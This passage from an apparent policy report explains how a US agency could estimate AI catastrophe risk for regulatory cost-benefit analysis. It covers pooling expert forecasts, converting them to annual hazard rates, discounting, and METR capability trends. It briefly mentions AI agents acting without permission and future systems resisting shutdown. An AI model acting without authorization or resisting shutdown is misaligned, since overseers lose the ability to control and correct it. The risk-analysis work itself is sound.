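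This conclusion is too strong. The required numbers of questions are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, as tournament participants do, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Larger errors take even fewer questions to detect. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will, and the forecaster's own numbers gave that result only a 5% chance.

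A tournament on hundreds of rare events is therefore feasible, and FRI has said it is working on better methods for low probabilities. But Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that success at predicting volcanic eruptions or bank failures might not carry over to AI.

They also give reasons to expect estimates that are too high. People who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. Their third reason, that the logarithmic score makes it rational to report the high end of one's range, is less convincing. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the number an agency needs to calculate an expected benefit.

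Reciprocal scoring would be a problem in a second tournament because FRI has published the first tournament's medians, and participants could earn a good score by repeating them. FRI could reduce the problem by asking about different events or relying more on questions that resolve soon.

### Replies to the argument

Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has a model of the future. That includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that restricting AI development would increase the risk, and she asks by how much. Her question is fair, although she has a professional interest in forecasting, since she worked for Metaculus when she wrote this and for FRI before that.

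Stating beliefs as numbers can expose a contradiction. Hickman imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand makes the overall probability at least one in 100,000, ten times the starting figure. Hickman doesn't point out the contradiction, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had said only "very unlikely".

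Her main example of success is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some news outlets were still running headlines that it would not happen. This shows that a crowd can do better than vague commentary about an unusual event, but not that it can forecast an AI catastrophe decades away, because the question concerned the next year, Russian troops were visibly gathering, and a Metaculus employee chose the example afterwards.

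In Growiec and Prettner's economic model, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay large amounts to reduce the risk of extinction even if the risk were low. If that is right, society can justify substantial safety research without settling whether the risk is 1% or 10%. The result doesn't transfer easily to an RIA, which compares one rule's cost with its benefits to Americans. An RIA would also still need some estimate of the risk, because under the loss figures used earlier, a risk of one in a billion would not justify a rule costing $500 million a year.

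Phillips-Robins's point that doing nothing is also a choice applies to an agency that declines to publish a number. Leaving catastrophes out of the benefit total has the same effect as assuming a hazard of zero, yet even the sceptics in FRI's adversarial study estimated 0.12% by 2100. Publishing a number would at least let the public challenge it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this and still object to presenting 2% or 12% as a measurement. Hickman quotes them as favouring policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk". An agency can test whether a rule fits that description by first comparing its cost with its ordinary benefits, such as less fraud, and giving no value to preventing catastrophes. If the benefits exceed the cost, the agency doesn't need a catastrophe forecast to justify the rule. If they don't, the agency should show which groups of forecasters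 give estimates above the probability at which the rule would break even.

The choice of endpoint also affects how much of the criticism applies. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about human extinction, which has no precedent. A cyberattack or epidemic that costs the United States $100 billion has much closer precedents, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and forecasters can start from how often those have occurred. They would still have to judge how much frontier AI changes the odds, but they would be adjusting a frequency based on some evidence.

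## How should disagreeing forecasts be combined?

Even forecasts of the same event over the same period disagree, and the benefit formula takes only one hazard. Pooling combines several people's probabilities into a single number or distribution. The choice of pooling rule can change the estimated benefit severalfold.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that, without a rule, a catastrophe costing $1 trillion will happen within ten years. Their estimates are 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 40%. The proposed rule would remove 20% of the risk and cost $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over the decade. Ignoring discounting, each percentage point of baseline risk adds $2 billion to the rule's expected benefit, so the rule breaks even at a baseline risk of 5%.

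The median is the middle answer, 3%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, 10.8%. For the geometric mean of odds, the agency converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, and it gives 2.9%. The last two columns of the table show how the pooled probability changes when one expert's answer changes.

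| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Benefit over ten years | If the lowest forecast were 0.001% | If the highest forecast were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3% | $6.0 billion | 3% | 3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.8% | $21.6 billion | 10.8% | 6.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | $5.8 billion | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The benefit varies almost fourfold, and the rule is worth its cost only under the arithmetic mean.

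### Why expected loss favours the mean

If exactly one of the five experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, the expected loss is the average of the expected losses implied by their five forecasts. Because expected loss is proportional to probability, that average equals the mean probability times $1 trillion. No other pooling rule gives the right expected loss under these assumptions.

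Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, reach the same result by working out the conditions under which each rule returns the correct probability. Averaging is exact when the forecasts describe mutually exclusive alternatives, one of which applies. If some alternatives are more likely than others, the correct pool is a weighted average. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

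The two rules can differ much more than that. If one engineer says a dam has a 50% chance of failing this year and another says one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds is one in a million. Few people would sleep below that dam, because the first engineer has a reasonable chance of being right.

The mean also adds up correctly across types of catastrophe. Suppose one expert gives 1% to a biological catastrophe and 10% to a cyber catastrophe, another gives the reverse, and both think the two cannot happen together. Each expert puts the total at 11%. The mean is 5.5% for each type, which adds up to 11%. The geometric mean is 3.2% for each type, or about 6.5% in total, which both experts would reject. An agency that builds separate baselines for biological and cyber misuse could understate the total risk by about 40% if it pools each one geometrically.

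Defenders of the geometric mean point out that if an AI incident led all five experts to triple their odds, the pooled odds would triple too, so the agency could update its old figure without going back to the panel. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. Tripling the odds of 10.8% gives 26.7%, but averaging the five updated forecasts gives 20.7%. The two figures would match, though, if the agency also gave more weight to the experts who had thought such an incident more likely, which it should do anyway if it regards the experts as rival hypotheses.

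Using the mean has a federal precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2012 study of reactor vents took the mean of its distribution for core damage frequency as its baseline. That mean was more than two and a half times the median.

### When one answer decides the result

In the five-expert example, the 40% forecast contributes about three quarters of the mean. The mean of the other four forecasts is 3.5%, and dropping both the highest and the lowest gives a mean of 4.7%. Both are below the break-even point, so the rule fails.

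This may be appropriate. If the fifth expert has a one in five chance of being right, most of the expected loss comes from the possibility that they are. But this argument for the mean holds only if the experts are equally credible, which an agency often has little reason to assume. One respondent may have studied the question for years while another picked a round number in a few seconds, and a careless answer of 40% distorts the mean far more than a careless answer of 0.1%.

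The geometric mean has the opposite weakness of being very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which people estimate badly. If the lowest forecast falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the geometric mean drops by more than half while the arithmetic mean barely changes. A single forecast of zero would make the pooled probability zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

The median resists both kinds of outlier, so it suits a large survey with some careless answers. It works badly on a panel split into two groups with very different forecasts. If 51 people say 1% and 50 say 25%, the median is 1%. If one person then switches from 1% to 25%, the median becomes 25%, while the mean moves only from 12.9% to 13.1%.

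### Shared evidence and adjusted pools

Experts on AI read the same papers and often work with the same people, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of equally reliable experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging forecasts from five of them reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.7 independent forecasts would, and averaging forecasts from a hundred reduces it slightly less than averaging two independent forecasts would.

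When forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, each lacks what the others know, so their average may be too cautious. Some analysts therefore extremize the combined forecast, moving it away from 50% and toward 0% or 100%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows, in a mathematical model of forecasters with unequal amounts of information, that extremizing slightly is more likely to improve the combined forecast than to worsen it. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

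For a catastrophe, the adjustment could easily go in the wrong direction. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 1%, find independent evidence of danger, and each arrive at 3%. In Tammet and colleagues' formula, the correct odds are the product of the two experts' odds, corrected so that the base rate π counts only once:

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

The result is about 8.7%, higher than either forecast, because each expert has a reason for concern that the other lacks. Multiplying the odds without the correction treats 50% as the starting point and gives about 0.1%. If the two experts had instead relied on the same evidence, the second forecast would add no information, and the result would be 3%.

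Extremizing in the usual way would also shrink the five-expert estimate. Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 lowers the geometric mean from 2.9% to 0.5%. If the experts share their evidence but are overconfident, the agency should adjust in the opposite direction. Dividing by 1.5 raises the estimate to 8.8%, so even with a modest adjustment, the choice of direction changes the result by a factor of 17. Without knowing the experts' starting points, how much evidence they share or how overconfident they are, an agency has no good basis for choosing the adjustment. It would do better to publish the unadjusted pooled estimate and show the adjustments as sensitivity tests.

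### Weighting experts by their performance

An agency could test experts instead of assuming that they are equally credible. The best-known method is risk analyst Roger Cooke's classical model. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure. Experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each quantity, they usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest.

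The calibration score is the *p*-value from a statistical test of whether the expert's results fit that pattern. The analyst multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of the other experts' forecasts. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool the best score on the seed questions.

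Performance weighting can give experts very unequal weights. Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first, five true answers fall in each of the two middle ranges. For the second, two fall in each middle range and three beyond each end, so six of the ten fall outside a range that should contain 90% of them. Their calibration scores are about 0.55 and 0.002, so the first expert gets nearly all the weight unless the second's ranges are extraordinarily narrow. On the five-expert panel, performance weighting could therefore produce anything from 0.1% to 40%, depending on who did best on the seed questions.

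Cooke and Goossens compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 45 studies, and performance weighting scored higher in 44. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same formula and seed questions that had set the weights. The result is therefore weak evidence that performance weighting gives better answers to new questions.

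Ten seed questions are also too few to tell good experts from lucky ones. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two calibrations would take 1,546 judgments. Weighting the experts equally avoids this source of error.

Calleo points out that the standard calibration score assumes seed questions are independent, but they often share a cause. In simulations with dependent questions, a threshold that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Questions about language models' test scores would probably be even more dependent, since one burst of progress can raise all the scores.

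A more basic difficulty is finding seed questions that resemble the target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI, and they have none on AI catastrophes either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with long-run views of the risk. An agency could still use seed questions to identify people who are badly overconfident about cyber losses or the spread of epidemics. It would be harder to defend giving someone ten times the weight on catastrophe for predicting benchmark scores well.

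### What Circular A-4 asks for

The reinstated 2003 circular does not prescribe a method for pooling forecasts. Where an agency can describe the uncertainty with a probability distribution, it must report ranges, low and high percentiles, and estimates of expected value, for which the circular gives the mean and the median as examples. A median is not strictly an expected value, and on a skewed panel like this one, the choice between the mean and the median determines whether the rule passes.

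For smaller rules, the agency can use a numerical sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes with different assumptions, data or analytical methods. The pooling rule is one such method, so the agency should vary it. The example rule costs $1 billion a year, enough to require a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. In the memo announcing the circular, OMB lists this requirement among the main changes from earlier guidance and warns that it may return a rule whose analysis is deficient.

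In a formal analysis, the agency would typically run a simulation thousands of times. If each run took its baseline from one of the five experts at random, the benefits in that run would be $0.2 billion, $2 billion, $6 billion, $20 billion or $80 billion. The average is $21.6 billion, the same as under the arithmetic mean, but the rule's costs would exceed its benefits in three fifths of the runs. Reporting only the average would hide how much the case for the rule depended on two of the five experts.

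### When not to pool

Saeri and colleagues found that median ratings of expected harm clustered around "substantial", but experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi process could not, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two sides remained far apart.

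A likely reason is that looking up facts would not settle many of these disagreements. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies about 40% of the root disagreements over existential risk from AI as disagreements about causal models, meaning what leads to what. About 26% concern forecasts, and only 19% concern facts. When two camps hold different causal models, neither model supports a figure halfway between their estimates.

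The 2003 circular lets an agency present the camps' estimates as separate baselines or scenarios, but it gives little guidance on what to do with them afterward. Legal Planet's *cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022) calls OMB's guidance vague on cases where analysts cannot quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence, and says decision scientists have not agreed on how to handle uncertain catastrophes.

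The obvious objection to separate baselines is that the agency still has to decide whether to issue the rule, and two baselines may give opposite answers. The agency can deal with this by calculating how much weight the more worried camp would need for the rule to break even. Suppose the experts who said 0.1%, 1% and 3% form one camp, with a mean of 1.4%, and those who said 10% and 40% form the other, with a mean of 25%. The rule's benefit is $2.7 billion under the first baseline and $50 billion under the second. It covers its $10 billion cost if the second camp has at least a 15% chance of being right:

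1.4% + (15% × 23.6 percentage points) ≈ 5%

The 15% figure depends on the panel, but the agency can use it without claiming that the true risk is 10.8% or 2.9%. Officials and the public can instead consider whether the more worried camp's view of AI deserves at least 15% credence, which is a more manageable question.

The agency should define the camps before it sees their probabilities, for example by asking experts whether they expect future systems to resist being shut down. Sorting the probabilities into high and low would create two camps on any panel, even one whose members agreed about how AI works and differed only in how they guessed. Pooling is the right approach for such a panel. The agency also does not need to make the experts agree before combining their forecasts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate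 alone, discuss their reasons and estimate again without having to reach a consensus.

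## How does a forecast for 2100 become an annual rate?

Pooling forecasts gives an agency a probability for the period the forecasters were asked about, such as 12% by 2100, but the benefit formula needs an annual hazard rate. To convert the probability to a rate, the agency has to assume how the risk is spread over time, and that assumption can change the rate by a factor of several.

### If the rate never changes

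The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate *h* is the same every year. The chance of getting through *T* years without a catastrophe is then e^(−hT), so the cumulative probability *P* is

P = 1 − e^(−hT)

and solving for the rate gives

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

Dividing *P* by *T* gives almost the same answer when *P* is small but too low a rate when *P* is large, because a first catastrophe can happen in a later year only if every earlier year passed without one.

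The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. At a constant rate over 78 years, that is −ln(0.88) / 78, or about 0.16% a year and 1.6% over ten years. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance, or 0.028% a year. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities within five years, or 4.8% a year.

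The Delphi panel's rate is about thirty times the tournament experts' rate. The studies' different death thresholds may be enough to explain this, since the tournament's was about 800 million and the Delphi study's was 1 million. Under a power law with a slope of 0.5, an event 800 times as large is about 28 times as rare, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. With a slope of 1, the Delphi panel's rate for an event of the tournament's size would be 0.006% a year, well below the tournament experts' figure.

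The choice of forecasters also matters. Experts and superforecasters in the tournament considered the same event, but the experts' rate was six times the superforecasters'. The Delphi figure is also a mean, while the tournament's is a median, and in the December 2024 wave of AI Impacts' survey the mean was almost twice the median. A different panel and a different statistic could therefore produce a tenfold gap even if the events were identical. To separate these effects, an agency would have to ask the same people about both events.

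### Why a constant rate is a poor assumption

A constant rate is reasonable for a hazard that does not change much, such as asteroid impacts, but the hazard from AI may change. The AI models of 2022 were very unlikely to be able to kill a tenth of humanity, whereas those of 2040 might be able to. If all of the experts' 12% falls between 2030 and 2050, the annual rate in those years is −ln(0.88) / 20, or 0.64%, which is four times the constant rate. The rate in every other year is zero.

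In the earlier example of a rule that costs $500 million a year and removes 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, the break-even hazard was 0.25% a year. The same forecast gives both a constant 0.16%, which is below that figure, and 0.64%, which is well above it.

### Using forecasts for several dates

If forecasters give cumulative probabilities for two dates, the agency can calculate a separate rate for the years in between:

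h = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)] / (t₂ − t₁)

Tournament participants gave forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and Hadshar reports the median for each date. Hadshar also gives separate medians for the five AI experts who were best at predicting other participants' answers. The table shows these medians as annual rates.

| Group | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | Constant rate, 2022–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
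| All AI experts | 0.044% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| All superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% | 0.028% |
| Five best-scoring AI experts | 0.004% | 0.024% | 0.051% | 0.039% |

For both full groups, the rate is highest between 2030 and 2050. But for the five best-scoring experts it keeps rising after 2050, so the tournament is only weak evidence that the danger peaks mid-century.

For a rule in force from 2027 to 2036, the experts' stepwise rates give a total of about 1.6%, the same as the constant rate. The match is a coincidence, since the constant rate is almost four times too high for 2027–2030 and too low for the following six years. Using stepwise rates also widens the disagreement between the two panels. For the years up to 2030, which the Delphi study also covers, its panel's rate is about 110 times the tournament experts' rate.

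The experts' rate jumps more than fivefold at the end of 2030 only because that was one of the tournament's forecast dates. An agency running its own elicitation could ask for probabilities at dates two or three years apart within its analysis period. It should also calculate the steps separately for each expert, because the medians for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people, in which case the curve through them does not describe anyone's beliefs.

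### Tying the rate to a capability

The second method starts from the reason the rate would change. Suppose the hazard is h₀ until AI reaches some capability and h₁ afterwards. If both rates are small, the hazard in year *t* is approximately

h(t) = h₀ + (h₁ − h₀) × F(t)

where F(t) is the probability that the capability has arrived by then. With h₀ at 0.05%, h₁ at 0.5% and a 60% chance of arrival by 2036, the rate for 2036 is 0.32%.

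Published arrival dates differ by more than two decades. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts for AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The earliest is 2027, from Leopold Aschenbrenner and from a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Metaculus's median was 2032 in April 2026, a model by the research organisation Epoch AI gives 2033, another model gives 2040, and the 2023 wave of AI Impacts' survey gives 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the latest date, a median forecast of 2050 for AGI from the experts on LEAP, the standing panel of experts and superforecasters.

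Some of this disagreement is about definitions. LEAP asked when more than half of its own panelists would agree that AGI exists, and they might take years to agree about a system that already met another forecaster's definition. LEAP's 2050 date also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. If there is any chance that it won't, the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is later than 2050.

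The AI Futures date has also changed. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 because of rapid progress at Anthropic. The table below therefore uses 2027 as an early extreme, not as their current forecast. It shows the average annual rate for three analysis periods of different lengths, all starting in 2027, using the same illustrative values of 0.05% before arrival and 0.5% after.

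| Capability arrives at the start of | Ten years | Twenty years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2032 (Metaculus) | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.43% |
| 2050 (LEAP) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.16% |
| Average of the three | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.36% |

Over a ten-year period, the choice of arrival date changes the annual rate by a factor of ten. At a break-even hazard of 0.25%, the example rule passes with the first two dates and fails with LEAP's date whichever period the agency chooses. It also passes on the average of the three, but only because the agency weighted the dates equally.

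A real analysis should use whole distributions of arrival dates. A median of 2032 still leaves about an even chance that the capability arrives later, possibly much later. But published ranges are hard to compare. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* warns that researchers stated different kinds of interval, so its author had to guess or extrapolate to put them on a common 80% scale. LEAP's members disagree even about individual tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the median forecasts for a hard coding benchmark as low, yet the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

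The annual risk of extinction after AGI arrives is harder to estimate than the arrival date. Hadshar reports that in the follow-up survey that assumed AGI by 2070, the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while the superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. The experts' answers imply a rate of only about 0.01% a year after 2100. Their rate before 2100 depends on when they imagined AGI arriving. It would be about 0.09% a year if AGI arrived in 2032 and 0.2% if it arrived in 2070.

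The experts therefore seem to expect most of the danger within a few decades of AGI, while the superforecasters' answers fit a roughly constant rate after it arrives. Only 23 experts answered, and they were asked about extinction, a much larger event than an RIA would use. Still, an agency that assumes h₁ continues indefinitely would contradict the experts. In its own elicitation, the agency could ask about the risk in the first five years after AGI arrives and in the following ten.

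AGI may also be the wrong milestone for misuse, since a model could help someone start an epidemic long before it could do every job. Biological and cyber misuse would each need a separate capability milestone, with its own arrival forecasts and pair of rates.

### Averaging rates and averaging probabilities

When experts disagree, the agency can convert each forecast to an annual rate and average the rates, or average the cumulative probabilities and convert the result. The two methods give different annual rates.

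The five experts in the earlier pooling example put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 40%. Converted to annual rates, these range from 0.01% to 5.1% and average 1.32%. Averaging the probabilities first gives 10.8%, which converts to 1.15% a year. Applying the 1.32% rate for ten years gives a 12.3% chance, which is higher than the panel's average.

Averaging forecasters' cumulative probabilities gives a lower annual rate than averaging their annual rates, and the gap grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose one forecaster's rate is 0.01% a year and another's is 5%. Over 75 years, their cumulative probabilities are 0.7% and 97.6%. These average 49%, which is equivalent to a constant rate of 0.9% a year. The average of their annual rates is 2.5%, which would make the cumulative probability 85%. The second forecaster is nearly certain of a catastrophe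 long before the 75 years end, so the high rate in later years adds very little to that forecaster's cumulative probability.

Both figures are correct, but for different periods. The two experts' combined rate is 2.5% in the first year, and 0.9% is the constant annual rate that matches their combined forecast for the whole period. To get each year's rate, the agency should calculate the probability each expert assigns to reaching the end of that year without a catastrophe, average those probabilities across the panel, and derive the rate from how fast the average falls.

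A panel's combined rate calculated this way falls over time even if every member believes the rate is constant. For the five experts, it drops from 1.32% at the start to 0.99% after ten years without a catastrophe and 0.76% after twenty. Ten years without a catastrophe are less likely under the highest estimate than under the others, so the weight on that expert falls from 20% to about 13% over the decade.

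An opponent of a rule might use this to argue for a lower baseline, on the grounds that no AI catastrophe has happened since 2022. That record counts against forecasters who expected one by now, but few did. Under the tournament experts' curve, the first four years had a 99.8% chance of passing without an event of that size, so an agency can infer almost nothing from those years about the experts' forecast for the 2030s.

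### Bringing an old forecast up to date

An agency using a forecast from 2022 should remove the years that have already passed:

remaining probability = (P − P_elapsed) / (1 − P_elapsed)

On the experts' stepwise curve, the probability for the first four years was about 0.18%. Subtracting that lowers their forecast of 12% by 2100 to 11.8%. If the agency assumed a constant rate instead, it would subtract more and get 11.4%.

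The larger correction accounts for what forecasters have learned since the tournament. Both tournament groups expected slower progress than occurred. If the agency moved the experts' whole curve five years earlier, every year from 2027 to 2036 would fall in the step with the highest annual risk, and the ten-year probability would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%. This correction is crude because it assumes that faster progress brings the danger forward without changing its size, and because the agency has no principled way to choose five years over three or eight.

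It would be better to ask the panel again shortly before publishing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that in 2023 and 2024 most of the researchers it covers moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo and Lifland then changed direction twice in little more than a year, and a major rule can easily take longer than that to go from first draft to final version. The agency could build its model so that it can replace the arrival dates at the final-rule stage without repeating the rest of the elicitation.

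### The analysis period and discounting

Under the 2003 circular, the analysis period should be long enough to include all the significant benefits and costs. For frontier AI, a longer period would include more of the danger, but the agency would have to claim that a rule written for 2027 models would still reduce risk in, say, 2056. Ten years is easier to defend for the main estimate, with twenty as a sensitivity test. If most of the danger comes after 2036, the agency should say that the main estimate leaves it out.

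Because of discounting, the timing of the risk matters even when the total risk is fixed. Suppose the example rule runs for twenty years. In one baseline the hazard is 0.25% every year, and in the other it is zero for the first ten years and 0.5% a year for the next ten. The table gives present values, with each year's benefits and costs counted at the end of the year.

| | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
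|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, constant hazard | $10 billion | $7.4 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Benefit, hazard in the second decade only | $10 billion | $6.3 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Cost of $500 million a year | $10 billion | $7.4 billion | $5.3 billion |

The rule breaks even at every discount rate with the constant hazard, but with the later hazard its benefits fall short of its costs by $1.1 billion at 3% and $1.7 billion at 7%. If the hazard does come later, an agency that converted a long-range forecast to a constant rate would overstate the benefit by almost half at 7%.

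The separate regulatory budget under Executive Order 14192 uses only the 7% discount rate. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* converts a continuing cost of $200 million that begins in 2027 to $163 million in 2024 terms. The budget includes only costs and cost savings, so the timing of a catastrophe doesn't affect it.

### From Ord's century to a decade of US spending

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, used a constant rate to argue for US government spending over a single decade. They began with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives

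1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk is the same in every decade, a 17% risk over ten decades is about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is at least five ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%.

They then consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. The benefit is $646 billion when discounted at 7%, with all the benefits at the end of the decade and all the costs at the beginning. The benefit is about $8 trillion,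 more than 20 times the cost, with the values they think are more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate).

Shulman and Thornley judge the reduction in risk directly, so neither of these benefit calculations uses the 1.85% baseline. The baseline only helps show whether their judgment is plausible. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is a modest claim, since it would remove about 5% of the baseline risk, while a cut of 0.5 points would remove 27%.

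Those shares depend on the constant rate. Ord calculated his 10% for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrived. Spreading that 10% evenly across ten decades ignores when human-level AI might arrive. If none of the AI risk fell in the coming decade, the baseline would drop from 1.85% to 0.81%, and the 0.5-point reduction would have to remove 61% of the remaining risk. If all of Ord's 10% fell between 2030 and 2050, AI alone would contribute about 5% per decade in those years.

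Shulman and Thornley recognise that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, but argue that people will probably be better prepared by then, which partly offsets the greater danger. Their argument is a fair reason not to assume that the annual rate rises steeply, but it doesn't justify an agency treating the rate as flat.

For pandemics, they also offer a calculation that needs no conversion. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, an annual risk of roughly 1%, and one estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. An agency could defend the 1% baseline more easily because it rests on an event that has happened, but the agency would still have to estimate how much frontier AI adds to it.

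## What do capability trends and recorded incidents add?

Frontier AI has a record of about four years, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while the record of severe pandemics goes back centuries. The AI record contains no catastrophe, but it is so short that it rules out almost no estimates of the baseline probability.

If catastrophes happened at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of four years without one would be e^(−4λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.75, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only rates above about 0.75 a year. The 95% upper limit on the rate after *T* years without a catastrophe is about 3/*T*. The example rule discussed earlier, which costs $500 million a year, breaks even at a hazard of 0.25% a year. It would take about 1,200 years without a catastrophe to show that the hazard was below that level.

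Analysts can get more specific numbers from the same four years, but the extra precision comes from their assumptions. Dividing zero events by four years gives a rate of zero, with a standard error of zero. A common correction adds half an event to the count, which gives 12.5% a year. Someone who initially thought the true hazard was equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year should now favour the lower figure by only 51 to 49.

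For most of those four years, models were also much weaker than they are now. For evidence on how the hazard is changing, an agency can look at measurements of model capabilities and reports of AI agents that acted without permission.

### From a capability trend to a hazard

The previous section tied the hazard to the arrival of a capability. The agency can use a capability trend to estimate when that capability will arrive, but it still needs the annual risk once the capability exists. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models.

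*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours.

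The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of the best models at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's estimates had reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR was then running short of hard tasks. After it expanded the test suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). Since May, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

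METR published new measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

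Suppose an agency decides that the danger begins at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. From 40 hours, that is about two doublings:

log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 2.06

Models would get there around July 2027 if their horizons double every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 at the older pace of seven months. Errors in the starting point change these dates relatively little. In a March analysis of its earlier task suite, METR (2026) estimated that noise in the task lengths might be inflating the best models' horizons enough to warrant a 30% cut, and could not rule out 60%. A 60% cut would lower the starting point from 40 hours to 16, which would delay the date by less than five months at the faster pace.

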